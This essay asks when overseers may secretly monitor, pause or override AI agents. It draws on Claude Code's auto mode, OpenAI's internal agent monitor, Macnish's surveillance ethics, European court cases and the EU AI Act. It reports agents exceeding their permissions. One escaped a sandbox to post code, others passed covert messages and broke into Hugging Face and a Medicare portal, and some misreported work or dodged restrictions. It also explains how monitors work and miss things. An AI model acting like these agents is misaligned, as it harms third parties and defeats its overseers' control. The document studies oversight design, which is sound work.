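# When it is justified to watch, pause or override an AI agent without its user's knowledge

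## What an agent does out of its user's sight, and who can watch or stop it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages and editing files. The person who gives it the task is its user. Many agents also have an overseer, who runs the monitoring and can step in. The overseer may be the company that developed the model, an employer, or the business that offers the agent as a product. It usually uses a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags whatever looks dangerous or forbidden. An intervention is any step that then changes what the agent does, from a warning to a shutdown. Overseers can do much of this without the user noticing, and people disagree about when they should.

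### A request to clean up old branches

Programmers who work together usually keep their code on a shared server and develop each change in a separate version of the code, called a branch. A branch may exist on one programmer's computer (a local branch), on the server (a remote branch), or both. Old branches pile up, and deleting them is the sort of chore people give to an agent.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such request, adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the local branches. The command would have deleted branches on the server, where colleagues may keep unfinished work, and Anthropic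 treats such a deletion as irreversible.

How much of this the user sees depends on the settings, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but takes read-only steps without asking. The user in the example would probably not be asked about the listing. They would be asked about the deletion, and would have to work out from the command which branches the pattern covered. Users accept 93 per cent of such prompts, and Anthropic worries that people who click "approve" all day stop reading them.

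In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, a second model replaces the user as reviewer. The listing still runs unreviewed. The deletion goes to the second model, which Anthropic designed to block it. If that model lets the command through, the agent deletes the branches without asking the user, who finds out by reading back through the session or when a colleague asks where their work has gone. Another setting removes nearly all prompts and checks.

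A user watching the screen may still notice a command as it appears, but the developer decides how much the screen shows. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reported that Anthropic had changed Claude Code's display to show less detail about which files the agent was reading, searching or modifying.

### Who is involved, and what the monitor is looking for

Several people could have stopped the deletion. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes four parties around an agent: the model developer, who builds the underlying model; the system deployer, who turns it into a product and connects it to tools; the user; and the third parties with whom the agent deals. One company can hold more than one of these roles, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. In the paper's example, a user wants supplies for a Japanese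 cheesecake, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let the agent spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

Third parties deserve separate attention because they never chose the agent and cannot see its settings. In the branch case, they are the colleagues whose work is on the server. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest name on a shared computing cluster, although it could belong to someone else. A user can accept risks to their own files, but it is less clear that they can accept risks on a stranger's behalf.

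*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer can intervene only if they can recognise that something is wrong and have the control to do something about it. With agents, the understanding and the control often belong to different people. The user knows which branches matter but may never look at the command, while the developer can stop the command through a monitor but cannot be sure what the user meant. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, finds that agents widen the existing information gaps between the companies that provide a model, those that build a system on it and those that deploy it.

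A monitor may look for misbehaviour by the agent or misuse by the user. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and take more initiative than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it was not seeing misalignment of this kind in practice, though it tested each new model for it. In all four cases the monitor protects the user, who is about to get something they didn't ask for and would normally want to know.

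In cases of misuse, the user is the suspect, since the agent may be doing exactly what the user asked and the danger lies in the request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated systems that look for suspicious hacking activity among customers who reach the company's most capable models through its programming interface. An overseer that steps in to protect a user has an obvious reason to tell them what happened, but it may fear that explaining itself to a suspect will teach them how to get past the monitor next time.

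Gardhouse and colleagues separate the two problems, as do Shavit and colleagues, who add a third category, vulnerability, for agents that an outsider has hijacked. In practice, an overseer may not be able to tell from the action alone which problem it faces. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. That agent was overeager, but a thief could have ordered the same search. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work, in which case an innocent user is treated as a suspect.

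### From a log entry to a closed account

With the lightest measures, an overseer only observes the agent. Logging keeps a record of what the agent did. Automated scanning adds a program that reads the record, either as the agent works or afterwards. Human reading lets a person see the session, including any private or commercial material in it. None of these measures changes the agent's work, but Shavit and colleagues warn that even monitoring intended solely for the user's benefit can lead people to censor themselves.

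Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study many cases to retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. The same log of an agent's actions can be used for all three, so a user who agrees to one use may not have agreed to the others.

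The mildest measure that changes an agent's behaviour is a warning to the agent. Claude Code scans the files and web pages the agent retrieves, and if a passage looks like a prompt injection, it adds a warning that the agent should treat the passage with suspicion. Blocking is stronger and stops a single action. The agent receives a refusal with the reason, then looks for a safer way to do the job.

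An overseer can also let the work continue with a less capable system. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, it sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in that area. An overseer can also degrade the output by keeping the user on the same model but deliberately limiting how well it performs. Anthropic built such a limit into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with the systems used to train them.

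Stronger measures interrupt the task. Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers make agents "time out" at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises them. Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. When nobody is there to ask, an overseer can shut the agent down. Anthropic's engineering post described this for unattended runs, but according to the company's current documentation, such a run continues without the blocked action.

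At the extreme, the overseer suspends the person's account. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a business customer labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access, including colleagues who did nothing suspicious. The customer sees an error code and can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

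The measures are ordered roughly by how much of the agent's work the user loses. The order would be different if they were ranked by how easily users notice them. A user will notice a suspended account, but can easily mistake a degraded answer for the model's best and build on it.

### How much the user knows

Notice of the case means that the overseer tells a user about an intervention in their own work when it happens. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and adds the action to a list, where the user can approve it and let the agent try again. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also showed users a message when it redirected them to a less powerful model for requests about cybersecurity and biology.

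When users are given notice only of the rule, they can learn in advance that a kind of intervention exists, but nobody tells them when it happens to them. Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development started out this way. The original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, stated that the limits existed and would not be visible to the user. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A published rule can still be unknown to most of the people it applies to. This one appeared in a 319-page document, and Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the passage. Within two days of the document's date, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could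 Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

No notice means that the overseer discloses neither the rule nor its use in a particular case. Clear examples are hard to find because a practice nobody disclosed can be described only after someone discovers it. An employer that logged its employees' agents without telling anyone would be one example. OpenAI's rerouting came close for some users. The company had published the rule, but at first only a test version of its command-line tool showed a message when rerouting happened. The other versions were due to follow within days. Customers who used the programming interface could check their request logs to see which model had responded. Users who had read neither the documentation nor the logs would have had little reason to suspect rerouting.

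An intervention is silent if the overseer does not tell the user when it happens, whether or not the rule is public or the user is told later. Shavit and colleagues recommend that deployers give users a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the work less than asking for approval at every step. They add that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Deleting other people's branches would not meet that standard.

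### How monitors go wrong

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. A monitor that flagged every branch deletion would never miss a harmful one, but programmers would soon switch it off. A more permissive monitor would interrupt them less but let some harmful deletions through. The same terms apply to users who answer prompts, so approving a harmful deletion without reading it is also a false negative.

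To judge how far to trust a flag, an overseer needs to know the base rate as well as these two rates. The base rate is the share of all checked actions that are dangerous. Suppose the agents at a large firm constantly delete branches, and only a handful of those deletions are unwanted. An accurate monitor will seldom flag a harmless deletion, but it checks so many that its occasional errors can outnumber the real dangers it catches. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, would then be low despite its low false positive rate, and most of the people whose agents it stopped would have done nothing wrong.

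A monitor's judgment also depends on whether it reads a single action or the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of the agent's steps on a task. A command to delete branches may look reasonable until the monitor compares it with the request that led to it.

How much a monitor's error matters depends on the intervention that follows. After a mistaken block in Claude Code, the agent usually needs only one retry, because it reconsiders and finds another route. A mistaken suspension can leave a customer without access for days. An overseer might therefore accept a monitor that often raises false alarms for blocking actions, but refuse to rely on it for suspensions.

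### Four views and three questions

Some people would have overseers watch every agent all the time, because nobody can know beforehand which step will do damage. Others would allow close monitoring and intervention only on reasonable suspicion, which is a belief, based on specific facts about the case, that serious wrongdoing is likely. They would also require the measure to be proportionate, or roughly no more intrusive than necessary. A third group would have the overseer tell the user what the agent is about to do and let the user decide. A fourth would set the threshold by expected harm, so that an overseer needs less evidence to act when the damage is more likely and more serious, weighed against the harm a mistaken intervention could do.

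People who hold these views disagree about how accurate monitors are, and how accurate users would be if left to decide. They also disagree about whether it is ever defensible to hide an intervention from the person whose agent it affects, and how much monitoring reduces privacy and trust, including for the great majority of users, whose agents do nothing wrong.

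## The case for watching every agent all the time

Advocates of constant watching want the overseer to run a monitor on every user's agent for the whole session, even if nothing has looked wrong. Their argument for watching leaves open what the overseer should do if it finds something, and whether the user should be told.

### Why not wait for a reason to look

The argument begins with harms that nobody can undo. Reading the logs once a week would be enough if an overseer could reverse every mistake, but an agent can delete the only copy of a file, publish a secret or send money to a stranger. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, works only if there is a safe state to return to, and irreversible actions may leave none.

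An agent can take many steps while its user is at lunch, and a large firm may run many agents at once. No staff could read all of that activity as it happens, so a program has to read it, and do so soon enough for someone to act on what it finds.

A series of actions may be harmful even if no single step is. Suppose an agent opens a customer list to prepare a report, compresses the file to save space, and uploads it to an online storage service. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they move the customer list outside the company. An overseer that checked the steps one at a time might approve all three, and one that started recording only after a suspicious step would record none of them.

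The last premise is that most of the evidence of what an agent did is in its own record, since it may work in a session that nobody is watching. Police who suspect a person, by contrast, often have outside evidence, such as a complaint, a witness or an odd payment. An overseer who will not open the agent's record without suspicion has to wait for a user to notice the damage or for a victim to complain.

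The case for constant monitoring is strongest for agents that can delete, publish, pay or reach other people's systems. Its defenders can add that a program can check a million sessions without a person reading any of them, and that checking every user avoids having to decide in advance which ones to distrust.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has put much of this into practice with the coding agents its own employees use. It disclosed its monitoring system in March 2026, and Shapiro (2026) then described it in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI started with these agents because they can enter some of its internal systems and read the documentation and code behind their own safeguards, so one could in principle influence how the company trains or restricts later models.

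OpenAI's monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking, run at its highest level of reasoning effort. It reads the agent's full trajectory, including the conversation with the employee, every tool call and its result, and the agent's chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts). It then assesses whether the agent's actions matched what the employee wanted and whether they broke OpenAI's security or compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of an interaction ending, it assigns a category and a severity level. If it detects a possible problem, it alerts OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams, and people investigate.

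Over about five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to people for review, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents to test them. No conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model works covertly towards a goal of its own. The monitor did not cover less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups.

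If each conversation counts as one trajectory, people opened fewer than one in 10,000 because of moderate alerts. Defenders of constant watching are right that the system needed little human reading, but critics are also right that nearly all the sessions the system read contained nothing serious. The ratio therefore does little to settle whether constant watching is justified.

The comparison with employees' reports is more useful. The monitor flagged every interaction that staff had reported through internal channels, and it found others that would probably have gone unnoticed. This supports the claim that people working alongside an agent often do not see enough to become suspicious. It does not show how much the monitor missed, because neither count includes problems that both the employees and the monitor overlooked. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently estimate false negatives in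 real traffic. In one test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to slip sabotage into the company's code, but OpenAI considered the test unrealistically easy in many ways.

The monitor found agents getting round restrictions, misreporting what they had done, and hiding doubts that appeared in their reasoning. OpenAI called these problems common, though it used that label for behaviour in less than 1 per cent of traffic. More serious cases were rarer, such as attempts to send code or user data to unapproved services, or the permanent deletion of stored data. OpenAI found no sign that the agents were pursuing any goal beyond finishing the task. In some cases its own instructions had encouraged the workarounds, and after it rewrote them, the workarounds became less frequent but did not stop. An overseer that investigated only after a complaint might have blamed the single agent and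 left the instructions unchanged.

The system's weak point was that its review came up to half an hour after the agent had finished, which could limit further damage but not prevent a deletion. OpenAI planned to move towards blocking dangerous actions before they run. By October 2026 it had also divided the work among several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, human responders.

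### A model that kept looking for a way out

The need to read whole trajectories became clearer when OpenAI employees began using a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a test in which the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, the company's workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for entrants to submit their results on the code-sharing site GitHub.

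A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, was supposed to prevent this. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The harm was slight because the model had only given away a useful training method. If it had published a password or a customer's data, closing the submission would also have been too late to keep others from reading it.

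In another case, the model got past a check that examined one action at a time, because no single action revealed what the whole sequence would achieve. OpenAI concluded that an overseer must also consider what outcome a series of actions would lead to.

The company paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows the agent's whole trajectory as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the work and let the agent continue if the alarm was false. So an overseer can watch everything and still tell the user when it intervenes, and even leave the final decision to the user, as it did here.

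To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop. It did no damage because the system timed out before running it. The low rating fits the outcome but is less clearly right given what the agent tried to do.

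OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It acknowledged that it had deliberately made the first version conservative, and it was still trying to reduce the unnecessary interruptions that constant watching caused for the people it was meant to help.

### How long it took to notice

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators linked other OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the timeline. In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another through a service meant for installing software. In July, agents being tested on their hacking ability exploited the same service to reach the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed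 the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This strongly supports monitoring agents widely. However, the estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

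The case also complicates the argument, because people at OpenAI had grounds for suspicion about six weeks before the break-in and the company did not act on them in time. A team there had noticed an agent's messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know of the message board or grasp its significance. A monitor would have produced another warning, but somebody would still have had to pass it to the right people. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

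The delay was longer in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal held no private data about individual patients.

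OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's address for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

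The evidence was in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days before anyone found it, the kind of delay continuous monitoring is meant to prevent. The company then knew for 29 days before the Australian government did. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". More monitoring would not have shortened that part of the delay.

An overseer can also keep quiet about what it knows. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers and traced them to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Watching agents therefore does little for third parties unless the overseer also has a duty to tell them when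 one of its agents has entered their systems.

In a later incident, in September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI says a monitor caught it, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. One success doesn't show how often monitoring catches such problems, but here the company found the problem through monitoring already in place instead of by searching old records weeks later.

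OpenAI has also shortened the time between deciding to stop an agent and stopping it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company introduced in November for its research work. Each research job needs Control Room's authorisation every time it requests output from a model. When a monitoring system orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are refused. Most of the remaining delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. In the long term, OpenAI aims to have severe problems trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

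### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, override the system's output and bring it to a safe halt. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

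Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's oversight duties for deployers weak. A provider must either build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer to carry out, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to do so. They also doubt Article 14's assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. Supporters of constant automated monitoring can use that criticism, since a program can keep pace with an agent where a person cannot.

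Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen and rank job applicants as high-risk, but not programming agents by default. Gardhouse and colleagues point to draft guidelines, published by the European Commission in May 2026, under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

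None of these duties applies yet. In June 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the Act won't require constant watching. Companies will have to monitor the recruitment agents they use, but generally not the coding agents their programmers use. A duty to keep logs also doesn't require anyone to read them, as the 54 days in the Medicare case show.

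### How far the argument reaches

A good reason to monitor a session does not justify using everything in it. A monitor that searches for attacks on hospitals will also read an employee's complaint about a manager and a customer's plans for an unreleased product. The danger of irreversible harm does not justify passing the complaint to the personnel department or the plans to a sales team. OpenAI's own categories already go beyond irreversible harm. For example, an agent that hides its doubts misleads its user, but the damage is often easy to repair. OpenAI may have good reasons to look for this, including the wish to build a better model, but a user could reject those reasons and still accept a search for sabotage.

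Defenders can concede this and instead limit how the monitoring is used. The monitor would read everything but report only a fixed list of dangers, and people would open only the sessions it flagged. OpenAI said in March that it had designed its system to reveal problems only in narrowly scoped ways. But the overseer usually writes the list and can add to it.

Constant monitoring is harder to justify for customers' agents than for employees' agents. OpenAI owns the systems its staff work on and is responsible for the damage their agents do. A customer's session may contain a patient's file or a competitor's code, and the customer may already have its own monitor. Employees' interests matter too, since few can refuse their employer's monitoring, but they know they are using their employer's machines. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separated the two settings, setting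 out close monitoring of behaviour for internal use and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external use.

The incidents of 2026 are also weaker evidence about customers than they first appear, because no customer set the tasks in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. OpenAI was testing its own models, with fewer safeguards than its products have. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company found that adding the software and standing instructions that surround ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. However, some customers intend harm, and tests of well-meant tasks don't measure how often that happens.

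Defenders reply that the victim is no better off when the agent belongs to a customer. The Australian government would have suffered the same harm if a customer's agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and it had not agreed to either kind of risk. A developer that watched only its staff would also show malicious users where they could work unobserved.

Defenders of constant monitoring can offer outside scrutiny to people who distrust the overseer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI would let independent evaluators into its laboratories. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring, while Apollo Research will receive flagged behaviour and records of interventions, and will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that worked covertly against its developers. This is a real check on a company watching its own research,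 but applying the same arrangement to customers' agents would let more people read private sessions.

The argument from severe harm seems to give no reason to watch an agent that can only summarise documents, because it cannot delete a server or make a payment. Defenders of watching every agent can answer that an agent's permissions are a poor guide to what it can reach. OpenAI had not given the agents in the Hugging Face case open access to the internet, and it had asked the Australian agent only to do research. But those agents ran on highly capable models, and OpenAI's own rules tied monitoring to what a model could do and did not require the same watch on every agent. After the break-in, which it called a "warning shot", OpenAI began to require monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its strongest at the time, used tools in training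 or evaluation. It extended the requirement to all work with tools only for the more powerful Astra class.

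## The case for watching only on suspicion and in proportion

Someone can accept that agents sometimes do irreversible damage and still object when an overseer reads the sessions of users who have given it no reason to. On this view, an overseer must have a legitimate aim and a reason specific to the case, and must use the least intrusive means that will work. Secret monitoring requires a stronger reason than open monitoring, because people who do not know they are being watched cannot object or correct a mistake.

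The view borrows from rules that already govern police forces, intelligence services and employers, so it comes with tests and decided cases. Courts and philosophers developed these for watching people, however.

### The proportionality test

To pass the test, a measure must serve a legitimate aim and be able to achieve it. There must also be no less intrusive measure that would work as well, and the benefit must be worth the harm to the people affected.

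Suppose a firm learns that a competitor has its unpublished price list. One of the firm's salespeople uses an agent that can open shared files and upload documents, and network records show a large upload by that agent the day before the list leaked. The security team wants to read the agent's full logs for the past three months, including every instruction the employee typed, every file the agent opened and all its working notes.

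The firm's aim of finding and stopping the leak is legitimate, but the firm should state it before anyone opens the logs. Three months of sessions might also show that the employee asked the agent to polish a job application, and looking for that would be a different aim.

Reading the logs can achieve the aim only if the list got out through the agent. The upload makes this plausible. Without the upload, it would be just as likely that someone had photographed the list, and the team would probably read through three months of a colleague's work without finding an answer.

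The request fails on the third question. The team can first check which file the agent uploaded and where it went, without reading anything the employee wrote. If the file was a holiday rota, the team has no reason to go further. If it was the price list, the team can read that one session to learn whether the employee asked for the upload, an attacker planted the instruction, or the agent misunderstood. Nothing yet justifies opening the other three months of sessions.

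Suppose the team then learns from the session that the employee had sent earlier lists to the same address. That gives the team a reason to open older sessions, but it still has to weigh the firm's likely losses against the intrusion on the employee and on anyone else whose details appear in them. The intrusion is probably justified if the employee has been steadily selling price lists, but probably not if the only loss is a single list that the firm was about to publish anyway.

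This last step is the vaguest. Macnish notes in *An Eye for an Eye* that people often call for surveillance to be proportionate without saying what that would look like, beyond an intuition that some acts are excessive. He argues that only certain benefits and harms should count. If he is right, the firm could not defend the search on the grounds that it might also reveal which staff were slow.

Whether to tell the employee is a separate question that depends partly on when the events took place. A warning of monitoring may change what someone does next, but it cannot alter a log already on the firm's server. The firm would need another reason to read old logs in secret, such as a risk that the employee would destroy copies elsewhere or alert an accomplice.

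### Macnish's theory of justified surveillance

The philosopher Kevin Macnish developed a more general version of the view from the just war tradition, the long debate about when a war is justified and how armies may fight it. In *Just Surveillance* (2014), he claims that the principles people use to limit the harm of war can be adapted to limit the harm of surveillance, though he does not claim that surveillance is like war.

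Seven of Macnish's nine principles apply to the decision to watch. There must be a just cause, and the watcher must act only for that cause. The watching should be necessary, carried out by a proper authority and declared by the watcher. It must also have a reasonable chance of success, and any harm it does must be proportionate to the cause. The other two principles apply to the methods, which must be proportionate in themselves and discriminate, meaning they should target only legitimate subjects and spare other people as far as possible. Macnish holds that surveillance is justified if it satisfies all nine principles, and that all of them except authority are necessary for it to be justified.

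Macnish discusses Hewlett Packard, which monitored employees' telephone calls to find the source of a leak. He thinks a company has some cause to protect its commercial secrets, provided the leaker is not a whistleblower exposing malpractice. But even with a just cause, monitoring the whole workforce could have been disproportionate, since it would have included innocent people's calls to doctors, banks and spouses. An employer that opened every agent session to find one leak would face the same objection.

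Necessity is harder to apply to secret surveillance, because an overseer who first tried every open method would alert the suspect, who could then hide the evidence. Macnish accepts this but still thinks secret surveillance is unlikely to be justified as a first resort, because less harmful methods will probably be available. On declaration, he similarly thinks that announcing a particular operation may ruin it, but announcing that an organisation carries out such operations usually will not. For AI agents, the equivalent is to tell users the rule for secret intervention, but not each time it is applied.

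The principle of discrimination leads to a puzzle, because overseers often watch people to find out whether they are legitimate targets. Macnish resolves it by judging the decision on the evidence available beforehand. Surveillance based on strong evidence was justified even if the person turned out to be innocent, while surveillance based on no evidence was wrong even if it exposed a criminal. An overseer that opened a customer's session at random and found a plan for an attack could not use the discovery to justify having looked.

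In *Toward an Imperial System of Surveillance Ethics*, published in the same journal, the sociologist Gary Marx (2014) objected that the framework fits settings of conflict best and needs extending to others, including contracts and care. He also questioned the principle of discrimination, because in an outbreak of a catastrophic, highly contagious disease, when nobody has grounds to suspect any particular person, it may be better to watch people widely, including the innocent.

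Much monitoring of agents looks more like care or a contractual arrangement than conflict. An overseer that stops an overeager agent from deleting colleagues' work is protecting a user who has done nothing wrong. If it applied the principle of discrimination to users, it would have to leave alone the people it is meant to help.

In *Response*, Macnish (2014) replied that his theory covers only adults who have not consented to surveillance, and that it allows surveillance that does good and may even make it a duty. This narrower scope protects the theory from criticism, but it excludes users who freely accept monitoring as part of a service. Macnish also leaves the problems of coerced or exploited consent to others. His principles therefore give more guidance when the user is a suspect than when the agent has only made a mistake.

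He also conceded that war and surveillance differ most over authority. In his account, a proper authority has a trusted and accountable role, given to it by a suitable body, and acts within a scope set by the context. An employer can point to its recognised responsibility for its employees' work, whereas a developer that reads a customer's sessions relies mainly on a contract it wrote itself.

### Two dismissals and two reversals

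European judges have applied similar principles to employers. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds states, but a state can breach it if its courts fail to protect an employee from a private employer. Two sets of dismissed employees brought cases on that basis.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had created a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. From 5 to 13 July 2007 it recorded his messages as he sent them, then asked him to explain his personal use of the internet. When he replied that he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

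The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), found by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect him. It listed six factors that national courts should consider:

- whether the employer told the employee in advance, and clearly, that it might monitor messages and how;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
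- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the aim;
- what happened to the employee as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
- whether there were adequate safeguards, in particular to prevent the employer from reading content unless it had warned the employee that it might.

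The company had circulated a notice that it would monitor misconduct, and Bărbulescu signed it between 3 and 13 July. The Court did not consider this enough. A warning has to come before the monitoring starts, and he did not appear to have been told how extensive it would be or that the company might read his messages. An overseer that relied on a vague line in its terms of service would have a similar problem. But the list does not require a new warning each time somebody opens a message.

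The Court was also sceptical of the reasons given for the monitoring. One Romanian court had mentioned damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and the loss of trade secrets, all of which an overseer might cite to justify watching agents. The judges in Strasbourg called these theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. They did not rule out such reasons in other cases. An overseer with evidence that a particular agent had tried to publish secrets would have a much stronger case than one that cited only what agents in general can do.

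The second case, *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* at the European Court of Human Rights, concerned hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket. According to the full judgment, the manager had found that monthly losses had grown from €7,780 in February 2009 to €24,614 in June. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones aimed at the checkouts, but told the staff only about the visible ones. The footage showed employees stealing, and the company dismissed them.

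In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8, by fourteen votes to three. The filming had lasted ten days and covered an area open to the public. Before the staff learned of it, only the manager, the company's legal representative and a union representative had watched the recordings. The company used them only to find and discipline those responsible. Warning any employee might have defeated the purpose, because the size of the losses suggested that several people were involved.

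The Court refused to accept that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing could justify hidden cameras, and said that only an overriding need to protect significant public or private interests could excuse the lack of warning. It accepted the cameras in this case because the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had suffered substantial losses. The suspicion did not have to identify an individual. By analogy, a firm that knew someone in a team of ten was using an agent to steal might be able to watch the whole team, but could not use that suspicion to watch other departments.

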